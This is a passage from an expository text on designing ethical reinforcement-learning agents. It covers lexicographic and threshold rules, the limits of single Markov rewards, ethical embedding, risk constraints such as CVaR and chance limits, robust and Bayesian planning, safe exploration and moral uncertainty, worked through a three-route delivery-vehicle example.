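A thresholded-lexicographic rule ranks policies by how far they exceed a limit on harm, and uses task reward only to break ties. With a limit of d, policy A beats policy B if

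max{J_c(A), d} < max{J_c(B), d}, or if these are equal and J(A) > J(B)

When d is 0.05, the fast route scores 0.10 on the first comparison and the other two each score 0.05. The rule breaks the tie by reward and picks the middle route, which earns 6 rather than 4. If every policy exceeds the limit, the rule picks the least harmful one, whereas a constrained MDP has no solution.

Setting d to 0 gives harm strict priority, so the agent prefers the slow route. This is a lexicographic rule, named after dictionary ordering, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters match. Lexicographic reinforcement learning applies such rules during training. The agent keeps a separate value estimate for each objective. In each state it retains only the actions with the best estimate for the first objective, then uses the next objective to choose among them. Joar Skalse and colleagues published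 algorithms for this in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

Learned estimates are almost never equal. If noise gives two harmless routes estimated harms of 0.0010 and 0.0013, the agent takes the first, even if the second earns ten times as much. The usual remedy is to treat small differences as ties, but this can make the ranking circular. With a tolerance of 0.05, the middle route ties with the slow one on harm and beats it on reward, and the fast route beats the middle one in the same way. But the slow route beats the fast one, because its harm is 0.10 lower.

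An agent can avoid the circle by comparing every option with the least harmful one available, in which case it takes the middle route. But if roadworks close the slow route, the middle route becomes the least harmful and the fast route falls within the tolerance. The vehicle then switches to the fast route, which is more dangerous, even though it wasn't using the safe route that closed. Small concessions can also add up. An agent that gives up at most τ of ethical value at each step may lose as much as τ/(1 − γ) in total, which is 100τ when γ is 0.99.

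A fixed threshold avoids these problems but gives no weight to harm below the limit. If the slow route earned 5.99, the vehicle would still take the middle one, gaining 0.01 per trip and injuring 50 people per 1,000 deliveries. No reward can compensate for even a tiny excess above the limit. Estimation errors matter most near the limit. After 100 trips on the middle route, there is a 38 per cent chance that the vehicle has recorded more than five injuries and would wrongly reject the route.

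Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, prefer a smooth function that gives diminishing returns to gains and exponentially growing penalties to losses. For example, if a gain of x counts as ln(1 + x) and a loss of x as eˣ − 1, a gain of 10 counts as 2.4 and a loss of 10 as about 22,000. They report that an agent with this kind of trade-off solved the toy problem BreakableBottles faster than one with a threshold, and that in some circumstances it also did better on the ethical objective. However, the function is very sensitive to units. If the designer changes the unit so that the loss of 10 becomes a loss of 1, its penalty falls from about 22,000 to 1.7. Smith and his co-authors regard how to choose scales for different objectives as an unsolved problem.

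### Judging the average or each episode

Thresholds and smooth transformations are both utility functions, written u, which turn a vector of returns into one number. Unless u is linear, the result depends on whether the designer applies it before or after averaging:

SER = u(E[Σ γᵗ rₜ])

ESR = E[u(Σ γᵗ rₜ)]

Here rₜ is the vector reward at step t. The scalarised expected returns (SER) criterion averages the returns over episodes and then applies u, while expected scalarised returns (ESR) applies u to each episode's return before averaging.

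Deschamps and colleagues imagine a delivery company that must not neglect either of two clients, A and B, so u is the number of deliveries to whichever client receives fewer. The table compares two policies over two equally likely episodes, using invented numbers of deliveries to A and B.

| Policy | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Average | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve one client per episode | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |
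| Serve both in every episode | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

SER favours the first policy and ESR the second. The first policy leaves one client with nothing in each episode, which may be tolerable for office supplies but not for insulin. Deschamps and colleagues recommend SER when the aim is a good result over many runs, and ESR when every run has to be good.

Optimising ESR protects people only if the utility function u penalises injuries enough. Suppose u gives the delivery vehicle its normal reward when nobody is hurt and 0 otherwise. The fast route then has an expected utility of 0.90 × 10 = 9, compared with 5.7 for the middle route and 4 for the slow route, so the vehicle still takes the fast route. The designer has to decide how far below zero the utility of an episode with an injury should be.

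An agent trained under ESR may also need a memory. If a truck must serve both clients, a fixed rule that ignores the past would send it to the same one every time, even when the other has been served less. The designer can add the rewards collected so far to the state, much as Sootla and colleagues added the remaining harm budget.

### What a single reward can rank

A designer might hope to avoid these complications by writing one clever reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show how little this can achieve. They consider any rule that ranks all policies by their expected returns J₁, …, Jₖ on k separate rewards. Suppose that a single Markov reward, which depends only on the present state and action, produces the same ranking. They prove that some weighted sum of the original rewards then produces it too:

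R(s,a) = w₁R₁(s,a) + … + wₖRₖ(s,a)

If no linear weighting reproduces a ranking, therefore, no Markov reward can.

The proof relies on expected return being a linear function of the discounted frequencies x(s,a). Because the ranking depends only on J₁ to Jₖ, two policies with the same values of J₁ to Jₖ must also have the same expected return under the single reward. The achievable frequencies fill a solid region, so a linear function can meet this condition for every such pair of policies only if it is a weighted sum of J₁ to Jₖ.

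Under a harm limit of 0.05, tossing a coin to choose between the two routes ranks above the fast route, which breaks the limit, and above the slow route, which earns less. No single reward can reproduce this ranking, because the coin toss's value under any single reward is the average of the two routes' values, which can't be higher than both. Skalse and Abate show that a single reward also can't reproduce the rankings given by lexicographic rules, or by rules that judge a policy by its worst objective, except in degenerate cases such as a limit that every policy meets.

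The theorem is related to one that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi considered a group whose members each have a utility function over a finite set of outcomes, and assumed that the group has one as well. If the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In the reinforcement learning version, the separate rewards replace the members and policies replace the lotteries. Skalse and Abate needed a new proof because an agent may face infinitely many possible histories and can produce only some of the lotteries over them.

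Harsanyi's result is a well-known argument for utilitarianism, and the objections to it apply here too. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that tossing a coin to decide who receives a benefit can be fairer than giving it to one person. A weighted sum cannot represent this preference, because the toss never scores higher than both of its possible results.

The theorem is about the ranking of all policies. It is much easier to find a reward that gets only the best policy right. Skalse and Abate point out that any policy that always takes the same action in a given state becomes optimal if its actions earn 0 and all others earn −1. With such a reward, the vehicle would take the middle route. But the designer has to know beforehand that this route is best, and because the fast and slow routes both earn −1, an agent that fails to learn the best policy has no reason to prefer the safer of the two.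 Skalse and Abate focus on the whole ranking because agents in complex environments seldom find the best policy.

When avoiding harm has strict priority over reward, a finite weight on harm can select the best policy but cannot rank every policy correctly. Any weight above 60 correctly makes the slow route best. But the middle route, with an expected harm of 0.05, should also rank above a policy that takes the fast route with probability 0.501 and the slow one otherwise, because this mixture has an expected harm of 0.0501. The mixture earns 7.006, so the weight must exceed 10,060 to rank it below the middle route. As the harm of such mixtures gets closer to 0.05, the required weight grows without limit.

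### Ethical embedding

A linear weighting may be enough if a designer cares only about the agent's final policy. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar showed in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021) how to find a weight that makes every optimal policy ethical. They call this ethical embedding.

Their vector reward has three components: R₀ for the agent's own task, R_N for penalties when it breaks a norm, and R_E for praiseworthy actions. A policy is ethical if it achieves the highest possible value on both R_N and R_E. The aim is to find the ethical policy with the most task reward by training an agent on

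R₀ + w(R_N + R_E)

They prove that a large enough w always exists if at least one ethical policy does. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies. Each unethical one may earn more task reward than the target policy, but falls short of it ethically by a fixed amount. The weight must exceed the extra task reward divided by the ethical shortfall for every unethical policy. In the three-route example, if the ethical aim is to injure nobody, this ratio is 60 for the fast route and 40 for the middle one, so any weight above 60 works. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem, since such a weight puts the right policy first without ranking all the others correctly.

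The algorithm first computes the part of the convex hull containing the policies that are best for some positive w. It then picks the one with the highest ethical value and solves a set of inequalities to find the weights for which that policy beats all the others.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues demonstrate it on the "public civility game", in which an agent on its way to a goal finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish aside, perhaps hitting another agent, or take it to a bin, which takes longer. Reaching the goal earns 20 and every other step costs 1. Hitting the other agent costs 10 on R_N, and using the bin earns 10 on R_E. Three policies are on the relevant part of the hull:

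| Policy | Task value | Norm value | Praise value | Weights for which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish regardless | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | Below 0.24 |
| Avoid hitting the other agent | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Take the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | Above 0.7 |

The third policy beats the second when 0.59 + 2.4w > 2.27, or w > 0.7. An agent trained by a standard method with a weight just above 0.7 learned to use the bin.

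The follow-up paper, *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022), derives the ethical rewards from a formal definition of a moral value. The definition consists of a set of norms and a score between −1 and 1 for how praiseworthy or blameworthy each action is. Breaking a norm subtracts 1 from the ethical reward, and a praiseworthy action adds at most 1. The ethical rewards in the civility game are therefore a tenth of their former size, so the weight that multiplies them must be above 7. The paper reports a weight of 0.71 for the training run, apparently by mistake. With the smaller rewards, that weight would give the uncivil policy a score of 4.3 and the civil one 0.76, so the agent would throw the rubbish.

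In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues extend the method to several values in order of priority. They prove that in any finite problem, some set of positive weights makes the lexicographically best policy optimal. They test this on a simulated car, with safety ranked first, comfort second and reaching the destination third. A policy that maximizes only the destination objective scores 10 on it, but −20 and −7.5 on the other two. The ethical policy scores 6 on the destination and 0 on the other two. The algorithm makes the ethical policy optimal with weights of 1 for the destination, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety.

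Safety thus has the lowest weight despite having the highest priority. The algorithm looks for the smallest weights that work, on the assumption that incentives cost the designer something, and on this map a safety weight of 0.55 is enough. But the penalty for hitting a pedestrian is 10, or only 5.5 after weighting, and each step of delay carries a penalty of 1. On a map where avoiding a pedestrian took a six-step detour, a car with these weights could score higher by hitting the pedestrian. Larger weights would leave a larger margin, but the guarantee holds only for the environment in which the algorithm computed them.

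That computation requires a complete model and becomes slow as the number of values grows. With seven objectives and about 820,000 states, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues needed 4.8 hours, nearly all of it to compute the hull. Most of the larger problems they tried took more than ten hours.

The guarantee also requires that an ethical policy be possible, a condition the researchers compare to the principle that "ought implies can". Suppose an agent can put two bags of rubbish in the bin only by hitting someone once. No policy would achieve the best value on both R_N and R_E. The agent would gain 20 for the bags and lose 10 for hitting the person, so with a high ethical weight it would hit them. Separating norms and praise into two components does not prevent this, because the final reward adds them together.

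### Learning ethics from ordinary behaviour

Ethical embedding requires someone to write the norms. Yueh-Hua Wu and Shou-De Lin tried to avoid this in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018). They assume that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever people are trying to achieve. Their method estimates from recorded behaviour how people usually act, then adds a bonus to the task reward for actions people favour and a penalty for actions they avoid. Unlike potential-based shaping, this is meant to change which policy is best.

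Ethics shaping is easier to apply than ethical embedding because it needs neither a full model of the environment nor a list of norms, but it doesn't guarantee that the ethical part of the reward will outweigh the task. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also object that imitating people teaches an agent their habits, which may not be ethical. If most drivers speed past a school, the delivery vehicle will learn that speeding is normal. They argue that norms an agent must always respect, such as a shopping robot's duty not to steal, have to be stated explicitly.

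### Is one number enough?

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising reward is sufficient to produce intelligence. For example, a squirrel needs perception, memory and planning to get as much food as possible. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022). They accept that reward matters but argue that a single number is not enough, and that even if such a reward produced general intelligence, the risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour would be unacceptable. Skalse and Abate, whose own results are mathematical, say that Vamplew and colleagues rely on qualitative arguments and evidence from biology.

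The two sides are partly answering different questions. A single reward may be enough to make an agent intelligent without being enough for a designer to express every ethical aim. Ethical embedding shows that even when no single reward expresses an aim exactly, some single reward may still select the best policy for it.

Another objection, from a reader of the essay by Smith and colleagues, is that an agent that calculates a vector of values and then combines them with a function u is simply doing single-objective learning with a more complicated objective. Under ESR, this is largely right, because the designer can add the rewards collected so far to the state and give the agent a reward of u(total) at the end of the episode. The objection fails if the state doesn't include those past rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all possible histories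 in the same way, their returns can differ only in scale and by a constant. Replacing one reward with another therefore can't make an agent averse to risk in the way that taking the logarithm of its return would, for example.

Under SER, adding information to the state does not help. The coin toss can rank above both routes because the rule applies to an average over episodes, and the reward in one episode cannot depend on what happens in the others.

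The same reader thought that vectors had two advantages, regardless of the mathematics. People can inspect the separate values to see why an agent prefers an action, and they can change the weights while the agent is running. For example, the operator of the delivery vehicle can see exactly what it is trading from the values (10, −0.10) and the weight of 60, but can't learn anything about injuries from the combined score of 4 alone.

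Other results support the view that single rewards are limited. According to Skalse and Abate, Shuwa Miura showed in 2022 that constrained MDPs can separate acceptable from unacceptable policies in cases where no Markov reward can. Silviu Pitis and colleagues showed that year that adding rewards with different discount factors can make the best action depend on time. Skalse and Abate add that no ordinary reward can express, across all environments, a requirement about what remains possible, such as always being able to return to the starting point.

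### Who chooses the weights?

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues separate the technical problem of building moral values into an agent from the ethical problem of choosing those values, and address only the first. In the three-route example, however, whoever chooses between a weight of 50 and 70 also decides whether 100 people or none are injured per 1,000 deliveries, even if they think of the choice as tuning.

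For some objectives, the user is the obvious person to set the weights. Deschamps and colleagues describe a passenger with a bad back and little money who weights speed at 0.1, cost at 0.5 and comfort at 0.4. At a speed bump, braking scores 1 and accelerating scores 0, so the car brakes. Because the passenger both pays the fare and feels the bump, they are entitled to balance cost against comfort.

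By the same argument, neither the passenger nor the operator has a right to set the weight on injuries to pedestrians. They gain from a faster trip while pedestrians bear the risk, and Nozick thought that a favourable total was not enough to justify this kind of exchange. Asking every pedestrian for consent is impossible, so the most plausible authority is a public body, such as a legislature or regulator, that answers to the people at risk as well as to those who profit. An operator could still compute and publish the Pareto front so that the authority could see how many injuries each option would cause before choosing, although a front becomes hard to visualise beyond three objectives.

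Software can also infer weights from people's choices or from their answers to questions. Deschamps and colleagues warn that people's choices may not reflect their real preferences, that preferences and social values change, and that a user's preferences can conflict with the norms an agent should follow. MORAL, one method they review, learns several reward functions from expert demonstrations, then asks the user questions to decide how to weight them. In experiments, a hostile user could not teach the agent to do things that the experts had actively avoided, though the researchers did not prove that this always holds. The method's safety therefore depends on which experts are chosen and what they demonstrate.

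## Acting under a rule when outcomes are uncertain

In the three-route example, a shield that enforces "never injure anyone" permits the slow route only because that route carries no risk. Every real road carries some risk, so a usable rule has to set a limit on how much is acceptable, and philosophers have found it hard to say what such a rule should be.

### The argument against absolute prohibitions

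Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argued that absolute prohibitions cannot cope with risk. An absolute prohibition treats a kind of act, such as killing an innocent person, as wrong whatever good it would do. But people can seldom be certain whether an act is of the forbidden kind. At best they have a probability that it is, so the prohibition must specify at which probabilities it applies.

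Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out three ways to apply a prohibition to an act that has probability p of violating it. The prohibition might apply whenever p is above 0, but then it would forbid almost everything, since driving a friend to the airport could kill a pedestrian and any plan for the afternoon could break a forgotten promise. It might apply only when p is 1, but then it would almost never apply. Or it might apply when p is above some threshold t between 0 and 1.

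Smith and Jackson's main example is an objection to the threshold, although the threshold looks sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes the case. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier. Under his moral theory, he should shoot deliberate killers but must not shoot anyone who is causing the danger unknowingly. Suppose that each skier has an independent 0.06 chance of being unaware and that t is 0.10. Each shooting is permitted when judged separately, because 0.06 is below t. But the chance that at least one skier is unaware is 2 × 0.06 − 0.06², or about 0.116, which is above t, so he may not shoot both.

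The last premise is that this result is absurd. In Huemer's version, if it is right to do A whether or not one does B, and right to do B whether or not one does A, then it is right to do both. The "whether or not" clauses exclude cases such as a bomb that is defused by cutting either of two wires but detonates if both are cut. The skiers are not connected in that way. A defender of the threshold could judge each shot separately and allow both, but a marksman would then be allowed to shoot both skiers with two bullets and forbidden to shoot them both with one.

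Repetition makes the problem much worse. If a vehicle takes a 1 per cent risk of injury on each of 100 trips, the chance of at least one injury is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A fleet that makes a million trips, each with a one-in-a-million risk of harm, has about a 63 per cent chance of causing harm at least once. To keep the total risk over 100 trips to 1 per cent, the risk per trip can be only about 0.01 per cent. A designer who sets a limit of "at most 1 per cent" therefore has to say whether it applies to each trip, each vehicle or the whole fleet.

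### How defenders of prohibitions reply

One reply applies the threshold to everything an agent does over time, so that each risk uses up part of an allowance. Huemer points out that even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was less than a thousandth of the threshold, they would almost certainly punish someone innocent over millions of trials, so the rule would forbid nearly any system of criminal justice. If each juror has a separate allowance instead, a juror who has already convicted someone with a 4 per cent chance of innocence may need stronger evidence than another juror in the same trial. Similarly, the delivery vehicle would have to drive more cautiously after a year of service than on its first day, even on the same streets and among the same pedestrians.

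Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) propose applying a threshold to each person's risk of being wronged. The marksman may then shoot both skiers, because neither faces more than a 10 per cent risk of being wrongly killed. Huemer's counterexample is a soldier who can end a war, and save many more lives than it costs, either by shooting one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being a non-combatant or by letting a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million people. A threshold of 10 per cent per person forbids the shot but permits the bombing, because each resident's risk is exactly 10 per cent. The original problem also returns when the same person faces the risk repeatedly, as a pedestrian does who crosses the vehicle's route every morning.

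Others would forbid only harm that the agent intends, a principle known as the doctrine of double effect. Nobody sends a delivery vehicle down the fast route to hurt people, so this principle would permit all three routes. It also doesn't remove the uncertainty in the skier case, since the marksman certainly intends to shoot and is unsure only whether his target is innocent.

A threshold also needs a justification, because there is no obvious reason to set it at 0.10 rather than 0.11. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* derives one from stochastic dominance, which rules out an option if another is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. In his example, a man has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. The game is worth 20 to him and painting is worth 5, but keeping a promise outranks both and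 breaking one is worse than anything else. If p is the probability that he promised, painting has a chance p of being worth at least 20 and the game has a chance 1 − p, so painting dominates when p is at least 0.5.

The threshold can be derived this way, but 0.5 would be a poor safety standard for a vehicle. The result also assumes that doing one's duty is an achievement worth more than any ordinary gain. If avoiding injury adds no such value, the slow route is worth 4 for certain and the fast route has a 0.90 chance of being worth 10, so the slow route does not dominate. Tarsney describes his answer to the two-skiers problem as intuitively imperfect.

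Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, explains why absolutists find it hard to assign values to outcomes. They want good consequences to justify small risks of wrongdoing but not large ones. Yet if some amount of good outweighs a small risk, a larger amount ought to outweigh a larger risk. One solution is to cap the total value of good outcomes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving any number of lives is worth at most 100, and killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. Saving lives then never justifies an action that is certain to kill an innocent person, but saving enough of them can justify a risk of up to 10 per cent. Close to the cap, however, further benefits add almost nothing, so the agent refuses even tiny risks for large gains.

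Huemer rejects absolute prohibitions. If an injury that is certain to happen counts against an act with weight W, then a probability p of that injury counts with weight pW, and a large enough benefit can outweigh either. This avoids the two-skiers problem, because if the benefit of each of two independent acts exceeds its weighted risk, their combined benefit exceeds their combined weighted risk. It also abandons side constraints in Nozick's sense.

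### Four limits on uncertain harm

Most of these positions have counterparts in reinforcement learning. Let C be the total cost of an episode, which here is the number of people injured on one trip.

| Limit | Formula | Closest moral view |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[C] ≤ d | Harms add up, and the average total must stay below a cap |
| Chance constraint | P(C > b) ≤ δ | A wrong is permissible to risk only below a threshold probability |
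| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | CVaR_α(C) ≤ d | The worst outcomes deserve more attention than the average |
| Worst case | C ≤ b in every possible outcome | No risk of exceeding the limit is acceptable |

CVaR is the average cost of the worst share α of episodes, such as the worst hundredth. It can be calculated as

CVaR_α(C) = min_z { z + E[max(C − z, 0)]/α }

where the best z is the cost at which the worst share begins.

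Adding a crowded route to the example shows how the four limits differ. This route has a 0.005 chance of an accident, but an accident there injures ten people.

| Route | Expected injuries | Chance of any injury | CVaR of the worst 1% of trips | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Crowded | 0.05 | 0.005 | 5 | 10 |
| Slow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

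The middle and crowded routes injure the same number of people on average, so an expected-cost limit treats them alike. A chance constraint that allows an injury on at most 1 per cent of trips permits the crowded route and forbids the middle one, because it ignores how many people an accident hurts. A CVaR limit of 1 does the reverse. But it also permits the fast route, because the worst 1 per cent of trips on the fast and middle routes all involve exactly one injury. A worst-case limit of zero injuries permits only the slow route.

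All four are limits, whereas Huemer's weight is a penalty, like a Lagrange multiplier that never changes. Limits on expected cost also face the two-skiers problem. Two trips on the middle route each meet a limit of 0.05, but together they break a limit of 0.05 for the day. A fixed penalty avoids this problem because if each trip is worth taking, so is the pair.

An existing CMDP algorithm can enforce a chance constraint if the designer adds a marker to the state that switches on when the accumulated cost first exceeds b. If the constraint uses a new cost that is 1 when the marker switches on and 0 otherwise, the expected undiscounted total of this new cost equals the probability of a violation. For CVaR, the state must include the accumulated cost itself. With z fixed, the agent receives a penalty at the end of the episode for any accumulated cost above z, and the designer searches for the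 best z.

Under each of these limits, a dangerous act that happens to hurt nobody does not count as a wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong even when they bring more good, may think reckless conduct violates the rights of the person endangered even if she is unharmed. A designer can allow for this by setting each trip's cost to its probability of injury when the vehicle sets out. The fast route then has a cost of 0.10 every time, whether or not anyone is hurt, so a limit of 0.05 on every trip forbids it and permits the middle route. An agent under an ordinary expected-cost limit would prefer to toss a coin between the fast and slow routes, but the per-trip limit forbids this too, because whenever the toss selects the fast route, the trip that follows has a cost of 0.10.

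A rule that assesses each delivery trip separately ignores the system the trip belongs to. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2003) holds that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. By this criterion, the risk may be acceptable for a pedestrian who benefits from deliveries to her own home, but not for one who gets nothing in return. A cost function that only counts injuries treats both pedestrians the same.

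Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, object that a limit on expected cost averages the danger of one moment over a whole journey, although a collision takes only a moment. They measure safety by how quickly the chance of having avoided every unsafe state shrinks:

λ = lim (1/n) log P(no unsafe state in n steps) as n → ∞

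With a 1 per cent risk at every step, λ (not a Lagrange multiplier here) is log 0.99, or about −0.010, and the agent has a 37 per cent chance of still being safe after 100 steps. If the risk falls to 0.1 per cent, λ rises to about −0.001 and the chance rises to 90 per cent.

Lin and colleagues' system has an emergency controller and a regular one. The emergency controller maximises λ on the assumption that the regular controller does the worst it can, so its protection does not depend on what the regular controller does. The regular controller minimises running costs, using probabilities adjusted on the assumption that the system stays safe. Lin and colleagues proved that their learning algorithm converges and tested it on a grid world and a simulated car that has to reach a goal.

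This approach needs no threshold because the emergency controller makes violations as rare as it can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such a priority implausibly fanatical when it applies to all of an agent's choices, because any reduction in risk, however small, would justify any loss. In this system, the regular controller still uses its separate actions to improve performance. But if λ is below zero even under the best policy, the system is certain to enter an unsafe state eventually.

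### When the probabilities are unknown

Suppose the middle route's chance of injury is no longer known exactly but lies between 0.02 and 0.12, while the fast route's is still 0.10. If the vehicle must take the same route every time and keep expected injuries per trip at or below 0.05 whatever the true risk is, it must take the slow route. This leaves the operator 2 worse off per trip than the middle route would. If the middle route's true risk is 0.02, the operator loses 2,000 over 1,000 deliveries to prevent 20 expected injuries, although the limit would have allowed 50.

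Philosophers disagree about how to choose when a range of probabilities fits the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a permissive view on which an agent may choose an option if it is best under at least one probability in the range. Applied to the limit, this view would allow the middle route, since the risk might be 0.02. On another view, what the agent ought to do is indeterminate. A third group of theories gives a definite answer by treating ambiguity as a reason for caution, and worst-case planning is the most cautious version.

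A robust MDP applies this rule to sequences of choices. The designer specifies a set U of possible transition models, and the agent solves

maximise min J(π,P) subject to max J_c(π,P) ≤ d

where the minimum and maximum run over all models P in U. The usual algorithm for the reward part changes the Bellman equation so that the agent picks the best action under the worst model:

V(s) = maxₐ min_P Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

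Because the algorithm takes the minimum separately for each state and action, it can combine worst cases that could not all be true. If one of two bridges is icy but nobody knows which, the algorithm plans as though both were. Taking the minimums separately makes the calculation manageable, but the agent may take a long detour to avoid ice that is on only one of the bridges.

A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to the models and updates them as it learns. If it initially considers every risk between 0.02 and 0.12 equally likely, its average estimate for the middle route is 0.07, above the limit. After 26 trips without an injury, the estimate falls to 0.049, and the agent may take the route regularly. There is still a 40 per cent chance that the true risk is above 0.05, so a worst-case agent would continue to refuse. The Bayesian agent loses less reward, but it relies on a starting belief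 that someone has to choose. Planning also becomes harder, because the agent must include its beliefs in its state to work out whether a trip is worth taking for the information it would provide.

In a partially observed MDP, or POMDP, the agent cannot see the whole state. It keeps a belief b, a probability for each possible state, and updates it after taking action a and making observation o:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o|s′,a) Σₛ P(s′|s,a) b(s)

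Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a child is standing behind a parked van. An approaching vehicle's sensor detects a child who is there 90 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when no child is there. After an alarm, the probability of a child is 0.009/(0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15 per cent, so a vehicle that brakes at every alarm brakes unnecessarily about 85 per cent of the time. Without an alarm, the probability is still about 0.1 per cent, so a vehicle that passes a thousand such vans a year will pass about one hidden child without an alarm. A good POMDP policy may slow down first to get a better look, which an agent that ignored its own uncertainty would have no reason to do.

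An agent can also be cautious wherever it lacks experience. If several trained models disagree by u(s,a) about what an action will do, the designer can replace the reward with r(s,a) − κu(s,a), where κ sets the strength of the caution. The vehicle then avoids streets unlike those it has driven on, or hands control to a person. But it also avoids unfamiliar things that are harmless, such as a newly painted cycle lane, and may never gather the data that would show they are safe. If the training data includes no snow, the models may also all make the same wrong prediction about it, which removes the penalty even though the vehicle should be especially cautious there.

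### Learning what is harmful without doing it

All these methods become less cautious as evidence accumulates, but collecting that evidence can hurt people. If a Bayesian vehicle starts with the belief above, then under that belief 26 trips on the middle route would injure 1.8 people on average, with a 20 per cent chance of no injuries. Someone who relies on injury-free trips alone needs 59 in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the risk is below 0.05, and about 30,000 to be equally confident that it is below 0.0001. An agent therefore can't learn which actions are harmful by trying each one enough times to be confident.

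Safe exploration is the problem of learning while always staying within a safety limit. The agent needs a starting point, such as a simulator, recordings of other drivers or a policy already known to be safe, from which it can gradually try new actions. With a limit of 0.05 expected injuries, the vehicle could take the middle route on five trips in twelve and the slow route on the others, because even if the middle route's risk is 0.12, the average is 5/12 × 0.12 = 0.05. As injury-free trips accumulate and the highest plausible risk falls, it could take the middle route more often. A defender of the threshold view would object that pedestrians on those five trips may face a risk of 0.12, more than twice the limit, partly so that the vehicle can learn.

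The algorithm by Vignola and colleagues applies the same strategy to continuous problems, accepting a policy only if it meets a tightened limit in many sampled models of the environment. It also controls how much the agent explores. Earlier methods often add a reward bonus for visiting uncertain situations, and the designer has to tune the size of the bonus. This algorithm instead requires each new policy to encounter at least a set amount of uncertainty in total. If the policy with the highest reward already does so, the agent does no extra exploration. Exploration stops when no safe policy can meet the requirement.

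The tests covered two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, with five runs each. The method stayed within the cost limit in every episode and came close to the best achievable reward. A version that checked the limit only in the average model exceeded it on both tasks. On the pendulum task, the method also learned faster than two variants of an earlier algorithm, ActSafe. Those variants explored without regard to reward for the first three or five episodes.

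The researchers then used a real remote-controlled race car, which made 60 decisions a second and had to reach a goal behind a pile of tyres. They measured cost as the kinetic energy lost in collisions. The car first learned from recordings of real drives and then continued learning on the track, in three runs. It earned more reward than its initial policy and stayed within the cost limit, while a version that used only the average of its cost estimates had higher costs during training. Both sets of experiments support accounting for disagreement between models, though three runs with one car are little evidence about rare accidents.

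The theory behind the method requires much more than the experiments used. To guarantee safety, at least one sampled model must be within a distance ζ of the truth everywhere, and the algorithm must tighten the cost limit by

ζ √n T² c_max/σ

Here n is the number of variables that describe the state, T is the length of the episode, c_max is the largest cost per step and σ is the amount of random noise in the environment. With four variables, 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 and noise of 0.1, tightening the limit by no more than 0.05 requires a model accurate to within 0.00000025. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing this accuracy can take many samples, but report that far fewer were enough in practice. The proof also covers a type of statistical model called a Gaussian process, whereas the race car used a set of neural networks.

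Caution during learning can permanently reduce the agent's reward. The guarantee of near-optimal performance covers only policies that the agent can reach from its safe starting point through a continuous series of safe policies. For example, a robot that is stable when it walks and when it runs, but falls at speeds in between, might never learn to run.

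## Uncertainty about which moral theory is right

With enough trips, the delivery vehicle's operator can find out how often the middle route injures someone, but not whether faster deliveries justify that risk. A consequentialist who knows every probability in the three-route example may choose the fast route, while a follower of Nozick with the same information rejects it. Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which of them is right. In the methods described so far, the designer settles this question by choosing a penalty, a limit or a rule. Some researchers instead try to build agents that can act while the question is still open.

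### Expected choiceworthiness

The simplest proposal treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about outcomes. Each theory i has a choiceworthiness function Wᵢ, which works like a reward and records how good or bad an action is according to that theory. The designer also gives each theory a credence Cᵢ, a degree of belief that it is right, and the credences sum to 1. The agent then maximises expected choiceworthiness by learning from the reward

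R(s,a,s′) = Σᵢ Cᵢ Wᵢ(s,a,s′)

One approach multiplies the value each moral theory assigns to an action by the credence in that theory, then adds the results. The main obstacle is that moral theories do not share a unit of value. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) illustrates this with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it onto a track where it will hit one. The paper's version of utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, so switching scores −1 and doing nothing scores −X. Its version of deontology counts only harm that the agent causes, so switching scores −1 and doing nothing scores 0.

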